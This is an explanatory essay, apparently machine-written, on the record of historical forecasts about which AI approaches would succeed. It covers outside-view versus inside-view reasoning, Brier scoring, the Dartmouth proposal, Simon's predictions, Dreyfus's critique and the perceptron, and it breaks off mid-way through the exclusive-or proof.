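# Forecasts of which approaches to artificial intelligence would succeed: their record, and what it says about outside-view and inside-view reasoning

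## What a forecast about an AI approach claims, and how to score it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s through several approaches. An approach, or paradigm, is a family of methods that share one idea of how to build intelligence. Researchers and commentators have forecast since then which approaches would work and which would fail, and these forecasts have influenced funding. Around 1973 a sceptical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end its support for AI research at all but two universities, according to one of the histories that Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Many such forecasts are now old enough to check, but checking them is difficult because forecasters often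 didn't specify what would count as success.

### The main approaches

Symbolic AI programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things and facts. Some practitioners came to think that a large stock of facts mattered more than clever rules, and began writing knowledge down by hand. The expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s held specialists' knowledge of one narrow field. Cyc, a project founded by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, aims to cover general knowledge. An entry might link "Bob" to "engineer" by the relation "works as", and an inference engine reasons over such entries in long chains of proof.

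A neural network is a system of simple connected units that starts with almost no knowledge and learns the strengths of its connections from examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large datasets. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers often train it further on tasks and feedback. Most language models use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 and built on attention, a mechanism for weighing each part of a text against the others.

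Proponents of whole brain emulation want to scan a brain in detail and simulate it on a computer, which would not require understanding how intelligence works.

Another position is about what makes methods improve, rather than about a particular family of methods. Its holders expect simple, general methods of learning and search to overtake any method with human expertise built in, provided computing power keeps growing. The current form of this position is scaling, which means improving a model by enlarging the network, its data and its training computation.

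These labels overlap, which makes it hard to say which approach won. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on a 2008 debate about AI, points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined tree search with two neural networks. Searching through possible moves is an old technique from the symbolic years. A partisan of either tradition could therefore count AlphaGo as a success for his own side, and a forecast that "neural networks will win" does not settle who is right.

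### Useful, better than its rivals, or as intelligent as a person

A person who predicts that an approach will "work" may mean that it will produce useful results, that it will beat its rivals, or that it will reach human-level intelligence. People regularly confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Expert systems show why forecasts of usefulness should be scored separately from forecasts of human-level intelligence. The first commercially successful one, R1, configured orders for new machines at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, so a forecast of usefulness came true. Muehlhauser also found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs like this one, not human-level intelligence.Scoring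 the whole decade as a failed forecast of thinking machines would therefore count most people as wrong about something they hadn't predicted.

A forecast that an approach will beat its rivals compares approaches, so an approach can lose the comparison and still be useful. Cyc's company still had customers when *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* appeared, long after machine learning had overtaken Cyc on nearly every task. An approach can also win the comparison when all the candidates are weak.

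Chess is the standard warning against inferring human-level intelligence from success at a narrower task. Some of the first AI researchers believed that explaining great chess playing would explain human thought. Programs later beat the world champion without having general intelligence. The same confusion can lead people to misjudge critics. A critic who says that deep learning will never reach human-level intelligence may be wrong, but he is not shown to be wrong by the fact that deep learning makes money or outperforms symbolic AI at recognising images.

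### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters can approach any of these questions in two ways, a distinction that comes from a meeting about a school textbook. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. About a year into the project, he asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ran from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how other teams that had started from nothing had fared after reaching a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. Asked whether anything made the present team more likely to do better, he said no, and that if anything it was slightly below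 average.

The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later, according to Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage. *Beware the ‘inside view’*, a later retelling by Kahneman, adds that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and nobody ever used the textbook. It also says that the expert, Seymour Fox, had written down an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's. He already knew the other teams' record but had not connected it with his own forecast until Kahneman's question.

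Everyone at the table had started with the inside view, which is forecasting from the specifics of the case. Here those were the chapters already written, the chapters still to write and the pace so far. Kahneman's question to Fox called for the outside view, which is forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of this one. The similar cases, here earlier curriculum teams, are the reference class. The share of them with a given outcome, such as the 40 per cent that gave up, is the base rate.

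The idea was in print well before 1993. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the research agency of the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated "singular" information about the case at hand from "distributional" information about outcomes in similar cases. They described an external approach, in which a forecaster asks "how long do such projects usually last?", and an internal approach, in which the forecaster asks what particular factors and difficulties operate in this project.

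They also explained why the internal approach makes planners too hopeful. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. People judge the plan by how unlikely each mishap is, and so underestimate the chance that at least one will happen. With ten independent mishaps at one in ten apiece, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The completion times of finished projects already include the effects of whatever went wrong, so planners who use them don't have to foresee each mishap.

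In a passage quoted in *Beware the Inside View*, Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when both views are applied with equal intelligence and skill. The curriculum story is weak support for such a strong claim, because it is one case and its statistics came from one man's memory. Kahneman himself later called the accuracy of the outside forecast "surely a fluke" and rested the argument on general grounds, that a well-chosen reference class gives the forecaster a rough idea of what range to expect. In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky still used the inside view. They proposed moving the expert's own estimate part of the way towards the average of the class, and acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

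The economist Robin Hanson applied this contrast to technology in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took in the past. A forecaster taking the outside view of an AI approach might ask how many approaches that their advocates once thought promising succeeded, and how long they took. A forecaster taking the inside view would ask how the method works and what stands in its way.

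The outside view is harder to apply to AI than to Fox's curriculum project. Fox could think of quite a few curriculum teams, but there have been only a handful of approaches to AI, and forecasters disagree about which past cases belong in the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that for some problems, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found, hardly any distributional information exists, and an expert has only the details of the case to go on.

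The outside view has another weakness, which matters more for AI than for textbooks. Kahneman and Lovallo called it conservative and said that it will miss extreme and exceptional events but do well with common ones. If most approaches fall short and one eventually succeeds, a forecaster who always predicts failure will have an excellent record but will be wrong about the one approach that everybody wanted to know about.

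Inside-view reasoning can make forecasts too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky's name for the habit of underestimating how long a project will take, is an example of the optimism. A critic who studies a method, sees no route from it to some ability and concludes that none exists is also reasoning from details. Kahneman and Lovallo counted it a serious error to treat an outcome as impossible because no plausible scenario for it comes to mind.

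Extrapolating a trend can be classed under either view. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recalls that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 1997. Many people would call that an outside-view forecast, since it needs no theory of how the programs play. But Kahneman and Lovallo classed extrapolating current trends as inside view, because the data come from the case at hand and not from a class of other cases. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that some writers also use "outside view" to mean taking other people's opinions into account, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to drop both terms as ambiguous. Kahneman and Lovallo's original sense is the useful one for judging forecasts about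 approaches.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is easy to score if it states an outcome, a date and a probability, and if there is a rival forecast to compare it with. Old forecasts seldom meet all four conditions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and learned little from them, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. Open Philanthropy's published summary adds that forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence and that in most cases there is no baseline method to compare them with. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that vague targets also explain why most attempts to forecast AI have gone badly. "Machine intelligence" has no agreed measure comparable to the ratings used in chess for decades.

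Newer forecasts are easier to score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had an answer by June 2023.

Where forecasters do give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for the US Weather Bureau. Write down the probability that the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, and write 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Square the differences, add them up, and average over all the forecasts:

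P = (1/n) × Σ (f − E)²

In this formula, n is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability and E is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. For yes-or-no questions, most people now count only the "yes" side, which halves every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, two people forecast in 2010 whether a neural network will win a well-known image-recognition contest by the end of 2015. Anna says 80 per cent and Ben says 30 per cent. A network wins. On the halved scale, Anna scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, which is better than Ben's score.

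In Brier's own example, ten actual forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30 per cent every time, for a score of 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42. The 0.19 means little without the 0.42 for comparison. The constant forecast of 30 per cent is the outside view in numerical form, and the gap between the two scores measures how much the forecaster improved on it by attending to each day's weather.

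Brier also wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report a probability they didn't believe, and his score achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she reports 70 per cent, her expected score on the halved scale is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 100 per cent to look bold, her expected score rises to 0.30, which is worse.

The score on one forecast can't show how good a forecaster Anna is, because she may have been lucky. Weather forecasters make predictions daily and learn from the results. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which the ranges these forecasters gave for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature about as often as the forecasters expected. Most people do far worse. When they gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure of, the true value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the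 time. An AI approach can take decades to succeed or fail, so anyone who forecasts one gets hardly any practice.

Most of the older forecasts about AI approaches give no probability. They can still be judged by a rougher test, used throughout *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, of who would have been more surprised by what happened. Cyc shows why the test is needed. Hanson had called it promising, and his opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had given it next to no chance. Events cannot strictly refute "promising", since the approach might still succeed later. But someone who believed Hanson about Cyc in 2008 would have been much more surprised by the following fifteen years than someone who believed Yudkowsky.

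The test is an informal likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that two views gave to what happened. If one view gave the events a probability of 60 per cent and the other gave them 10 per cent, the events favour the first view by six to one. A forecaster who spread his probability over many outcomes gains or loses little. On whether AI would arrive before brain emulation, for instance, the retrospective counts the result as only a small point in Yudkowsky's favour, because both men had been very unsure about dates. The test's weakness is that the judge has to supply the probabilities the forecasters left out, and does so already knowing what happened.

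### What goes wrong when people judge old forecasts

Vague wording can make even a precise-sounding forecast hard to score. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Out of context, this reads as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, and a reader who wants Simon to be wrong will take it that way. But Muehlhauser points out that Simon goes on to say, in the same paragraph, that people will keep their advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service work. This makes his claim about machine intelligence much less clear.

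Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. Kahneman and Tversky, citing 1975 work by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, warned that it leads experts to overestimate how predictable outcomes are. When we judge AI forecasts, it makes the forecasters who were wrong look foolish and those who were right look as if they had merely read the evidence. Reading the original texts only partly corrects for this. Muehlhauser asked himself whether the critics of early AI would have persuaded him at the time. He guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantive of them, would have, but said he could not be confident.

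Selection also distorts the record, because people remember and repeat the forecasts that proved spectacularly right or wrong. In one of the most repeated, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald", but people still repeat the forecast because the error is so striking. Famous successes deserve the same suspicion. If 64 commentators each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right and will seem to have a good method.

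Larger collections do not solve this problem by themselves. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one much-used collection come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* instead tries to solve the problem by looking for every checkable prediction in a single long document, including the embarrassing ones.

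The nine cases below run from the founders of symbolic AI to a bet due to be settled in January 2027. They are not a random sample, because each forecast was written down and publicly debated. Such forecasts are probably bolder than most, and the people who made them better known. So if enthusiasts were wrong in six of the nine cases, that would not show that enthusiasts are wrong two-thirds of the time in general. The cases are more useful for showing what each forecaster relied on and where the reasoning was sound or failed.

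## The founders of symbolic AI and their critic Hubert Dreyfus, 1955–1992

In August 1955 four researchers proposed a summer project on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics there, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had founded information theory. The meeting took place in 1956, and histories usually credit it with naming the field. People also cite the proposal as a classic example of overconfidence, which is only partly fair.

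### A summer plan and four ten-year predictions

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They proposed that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected the group to make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in that time.

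The conjecture has no deadline, so disappointing results that summer could not refute it. It also leaves the method fairly open. The proposers speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which is close to the central idea of symbolic AI. But they also listed networks of artificial neurons among their seven problem areas, and Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in such a network. They were more definite about hardware. They allowed that existing computers might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of the machines.

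Herbert Simon made forecasts that are much easier to score. He gave them in a November 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the following year. Dreyfus quoted them in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Simon predicted four developments within ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

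None of the four predictions came true by the deadline. According to Dreyfus, no program in 1965 could play even amateur chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years late. A reasonable date for the theorem is 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. That proof fulfilled only half of Simon's prediction, because a person had thought of the conjecture.

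The music prediction has no clear date of fulfillment, because Simon named no critics and no test. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but fooling an audience with an imitation is different from winning over critics. The psychology prediction failed, and most theories in psychology are still not programs. Psychologists did come to describe the mind as processing information, but counting that as a success for Simon would mean stretching his phrase about "qualitative statements".

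### What the founders had seen

Simon and Newell were optimistic because of programs they had built with the programmer J. C. Shaw. Their Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, searching for known results that implied it. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which possibilities to try. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it.

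The General Problem Solver, or GPS, followed two years later. A user supplied a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted operations. GPS compared its current position with the goal, chose an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference remained. If it couldn't yet apply the chosen operation, it first solved the smaller problem of reaching a position where it could. It could work out how to ferry missionaries and cannibals across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

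Newell and Simon also asked people to think aloud while solving the same logic problems, and compared the transcripts with the program's steps. The match was close enough that they called GPS a good first approximation to a theory of some kinds of human thinking. Their inside-view case was respectable, because they had a mechanism that solved problems people find hard, in steps that resembled human ones, and it seemed that better heuristics would let it do more. In 1958 they and Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they still needed. Newell had been more cautious in 1955, when he surveyed the mechanisms a chess program might use and found them so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work.

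The field's founders also had an outside-view reason for confidence, though they didn't state it. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest that the Dartmouth group had a long record of getting useful results from simple models of complex problems. Intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly trained people, and in 1955 nobody had a strong reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

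### Why success on small problems misled them

In noughts and crosses, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 different orders, and a computer can try them all. Chess has far too many possibilities for that. If a player has 30 legal moves in every position, a program that looks 10 steps ahead, counting each side's move as one step, must consider 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. At a million sequences a second, choosing one move would take almost 19 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two steps further in the same time. This rapid growth in the number of possibilities is called the combinatorial explosion.

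The Dartmouth proposers knew that trying every answer in turn was inefficient. The founders used heuristics to discard unpromising branches. If a program keeps only 3 of the 30 moves at each step, ten steps produce 59,049 sequences, which is manageable. But the program may discard the winning move. If each cut has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the move that matters, a ten-step combination has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving all the cuts. Newell saw this difficulty with queen sacrifices, which usually lose but occasionally win. He suggested that the program examine them occasionally at random. Dreyfus replied that a player needs to examine them when they are relevant, and no known heuristic could identify when that was.

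A crude search can do well on small problems, so it is easy to credit a program's heuristics for success that didn't depend on them. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs were therefore weak evidence that heuristics were the key to problem solving.

The programmers also did some of the thinking. For a version of GPS that could plan, Newell, Shaw and Simon divided its twelve logical operations into eight "essential" ones, which change an expression a lot, and four "inessential" ones, such as swapping the order of two symbols. The program could set aside the inessential ones, solve a simplified problem, and use the solution as a plan. Dreyfus pointed out that deciding which operations were essential was the part that required insight, and that people had done it before the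 program ran.

Enthusiastic descriptions then made modest results seem more important than they were. In 1958 the three researchers announced that they had written a chess program. In its last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for its proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one of the first theorems in Euclid. He said the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for two thousand years, but Pappus had published it around the year 300.

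### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no training in computing. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which hired Dreyfus through him to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon (Brey 2001). In a scathing report, Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy, and the field's idea of progress to that of a man who climbs a tree and claims to be on his way to the moon.

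Dreyfus's outside-view argument was that AI projects repeatedly had early success, made bold claims and then met unexpected difficulty. His best example was language translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five US government agencies then spent about $16 million on translation in ten years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built that dictionary, thought the outlook for high-quality automatic translation was "grim". Herbert Gelernter, who worked on geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by 1963.

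This is a weak base rate because Dreyfus looked at only four areas (games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition), all about ten years old and sharing many of the same ideas and sometimes the same people. One of the four doesn't fit the pattern, since he conceded that pattern recognition had had no easy early successes. A field can also stall for a decade and then recover. Dreyfus strengthened his case with an inside-view explanation of why the projects had stalled, based on human abilities that he thought explicit rules could not capture.

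He called the first of these fringe consciousness. A chess player says "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended" without having checked every piece in turn, and only then starts to calculate. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus thought the rest of the board influences where a player looks even though the player doesn't explicitly examine it, much as someone notices a ticking clock only when it stops.

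People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, a judgement that GPS's programmers had supplied by hand. And they tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches away when said to a child in a crowd and a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and the listener works out the meaning only as precisely as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought that recognising complicated patterns combined all three abilities. A person can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, without a list of features that every Cézanne shares.

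Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse race to argue that programmers couldn't solve the problem just by writing down the missing knowledge. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, past results and jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and in some races such a fact decides the result. A program could never finish checking every fact of this kind, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. A rule for deciding which facts are relevant wouldn't help, because the program would need another rule to decide when that one applies, and so on without end.

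He expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), in which he argued that AI researchers relied on four assumptions: that the brain works with something like on-off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be put into such rules, and that the world consists of separate facts. By the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he regarded symbolic AI as a research programme in decline. He also doubted that neural networks would generalise from examples as people do.

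Newell and Simon vigorously criticised the 1965 report, and Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which addressed the charge that Simon had hidden his difficulties. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers mostly ignored the report's arguments and, when they did respond, often misrepresented them in ways anyone could detect by checking the original.

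### What Dreyfus got right and what later programs put in doubt

Dreyfus was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the government cancelled its funding for the research. He was also largely right about the reason. Programmers never managed to write enough rules to handle ordinary language, and the programs that now translate well learned from enormous amounts of text instead.

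His treatment of chess is more mixed. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, though he admitted that in a finite game like chess the obstacle was only practical. In his view, every available heuristic either risked discarding good moves or left the number of positions growing exponentially. Programmers made this growth manageable with alpha-beta pruning, which skips only those branches that provably cannot change the choice of move. At best it reduces the ten-step search from 30¹⁰ positions to about 2 × 30⁵, or 49 million. The number still grows exponentially, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Such programs beat chess masters, although Dreyfus was right that they would not choose moves as masters do.

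Dreyfus's position on language is harder to defend. He relied on an argument by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation, about the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a child who finds his toy in a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work out that "pen" here doesn't mean a writing instrument, because that takes knowledge of how big boxes and pens are, and people know too many such facts for anyone to list. Language models now handle sentences like this routinely without having been given such a list. Bar-Hillel did think, though, that good translation would require programs that could learn in a sophisticated sense. Dreyfus quoted him on this but argued that learning could not solve the problem, since learning a language already required the human abilities that programs lacked.

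How badly this counts against Dreyfus depends on what he meant by a digital computer. He wrote that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Taken literally, that is false, because language models run on digital computers. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus wrote loosely and usually meant a digital computer programmed with the symbolic techniques of the time. On this more charitable reading, language models are closer to a vindication, because their knowledge lies in learned connection strengths rather than in hand-written rules.

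The charitable reading, that hand-written rules would not be enough, fits most of Dreyfus's examples but makes his forecast much weaker. It leaves open the possibility that some other program for the same machine would succeed, though Dreyfus gave his readers little reason to expect one. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but said the calculation would take prohibitively long. He did not foresee that a network far simpler than a brain might be enough. He was therefore largely right about symbolic AI but largely wrong about what computers would eventually do.

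Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides on the report, judged that neural networks had come to outperform people in three of the four areas Dreyfus had called stagnant, all except problem solving. That is generous on translation, where skilled human translators are still hard to match. The exception for problem solving is also out of date, since language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Dreyfus had predicted both how machines would differ from people and what they would be unable to do. These results count against the second kind of prediction, though they don't show that programs notice an undefended rook the way a person does.

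### Could anyone have known at the time?

Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge five famous AI predictions without using hindsight. For each, they asked what kind of claim it was and what supported it, such as a causal model, expert judgement or the outside view. They extracted a falsifiable version of each prediction, looked for unstated assumptions, and asked whether the forecaster had the quick feedback that makes expert judgement trustworthy.

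Armstrong and colleagues found the Dartmouth proposal reasonable for its time but very wrong. The proposers were the best experts available, had divided the problem sensibly into parts, and had practical experience of what computers could do. Armstrong and colleagues fault them mainly for not saying that some parts might be hard. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was implicitly assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

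"Very wrong" is a little harsh, since the proposal promised only a significant advance on one or more problems. A reader discussing an online version of the analysis, *AI prediction case study 1*, suggested a better comparison. The proposal gives a scope, a team and a schedule, so it can be judged alongside other ambitious research projects, which routinely overrun. On that view, the summer plan was an example of the planning fallacy, as was the plan for Kahneman's textbook.

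The 2014 remark that none of the proposal's tasks had been completed is also out of date, now that programs use language fluently. But this progress doesn't vindicate the conjecture, because McCarthy and his co-authors expected machines to acquire these abilities through people describing them precisely. Language models acquired many of them although nobody can yet describe in detail how those abilities work.

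Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965, and often right for the right reasons. They faulted him for pushing his conclusions to extremes, as when he wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". They also thought that readers in 1965 would have been justified in finding him implausible, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts based on little but his own judgement. They concluded that the Dartmouth proposal should, by any reasonable measure, have been more reliable than Dreyfus, but that he proved more reliable. This is one pair of cases, picked because both were famous, and Armstrong and colleagues warned that outsiders who contradict experts are usually wrong. In their view, AI researchers should have allowed that Dreyfus might be partly right and watched whether the cycle of success and stalling continued.

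Muehlhauser gives reasons to doubt that the experts were as united as this account implies. He places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, but most early AI papers contained no forecast of how fast the field would move, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The most striking example of a more cautious expert is Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal. In 1961 he said that tasks like translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, one that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and in which no single component had an easily described function. His description fits a neural network fairly well and predates Dreyfus's report by four years, but he did not expect simulating nerve cells to produce spectacular results soon.

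At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who had opened his lecture by saying he was no expert on computers. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and remained unconvinced.

The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. The optimists were a minority by then, but the survey followed several years of disappointment, and the same people might have answered differently in 1960.

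Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the field at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. After more than 40 hours, and with a funder waiting for an answer, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's.

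## Neural networks, dismissed and revived, 1958–2012

By the time Shannon described a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already built a primitive one. His perceptron was a neural network that learned to sort images. Rosenblatt demonstrated it in simulation in 1958, and his team at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, then built it in hardware as the Mark 1. Over the next half century, most AI researchers gave up on neural networks, regained interest, lost it again and finally adopted them.

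### How the perceptron worked and what people expected of it

The Mark 1 had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved. Each intermediate unit took signals from up to 40 sensors, chosen at random, and switched on if the signals were strong enough. These connections never changed. The machine learned only by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections from the intermediate units to the output units.

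An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. To train the machine, someone shows it an image and checks the answer. If the answer is right, the weights stay the same. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, the weights of its active connections go up by a fixed amount, and if it came on when it should have stayed off, they go down.

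Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", which means switching on when at least one input is 1. It switches on when its weighted total reaches a threshold of 0.5. Its weights start at 0, and each correction is 0.5. For the input (1, 0), its total is 0 and it wrongly stays off, so the first weight rises to 0.5. It also wrongly stays off for (0, 1), so the second weight rises to 0.5. The totals for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are now 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and all four answers are right.

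Rosenblatt proved that this procedure always succeeds in a finite number of steps if some set of weights gives the right answers. The theorem attracted many researchers to the field, but they couldn't use it to determine which tasks have such weights.

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron, which it was funding, to the press in Washington. The simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that after one more step, which he admitted was difficult, they would instantly translate speech into another language.

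Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had encouraged them, and in 1959 he wrote that his machine was the first "capable of having original ideas". Neural networks now recognise faces and translate speech, so his more specific forecasts came true. He gave no dates, but readers in 1958 would hardly have guessed that these abilities were about half a century away, or that they would require much larger networks and a training method he didn't have.

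Rosenblatt's technical writing was more careful. The perceptron treated two images as similar if they activated many of the same sensors, so after learning from squares on the left it couldn't recognise a square on the right. Rosenblatt acknowledged this, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. He was most puzzled by how a machine could separate a figure from its background and how it could recognise abstract relations between objects.

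### Exclusive-or, and what Minsky and Papert proved

Some tasks are impossible for a single threshold unit whatever its weights. The simplest is exclusive-or, which means switching on when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The unit switches on when its total is at least θ, so the four possible inputs require:

- for (0, 0), which should leave it off: 0 < θ
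- for (1, 0), which should switch it on: w₁ ≥ θ
- for (0, 1), which should switch it on: w₂ ≥ θ
- for (1, 1), which should leave it off: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, which is greater than θ because θ is positive. That contradicts the fourth inequality, so no such weights exist.

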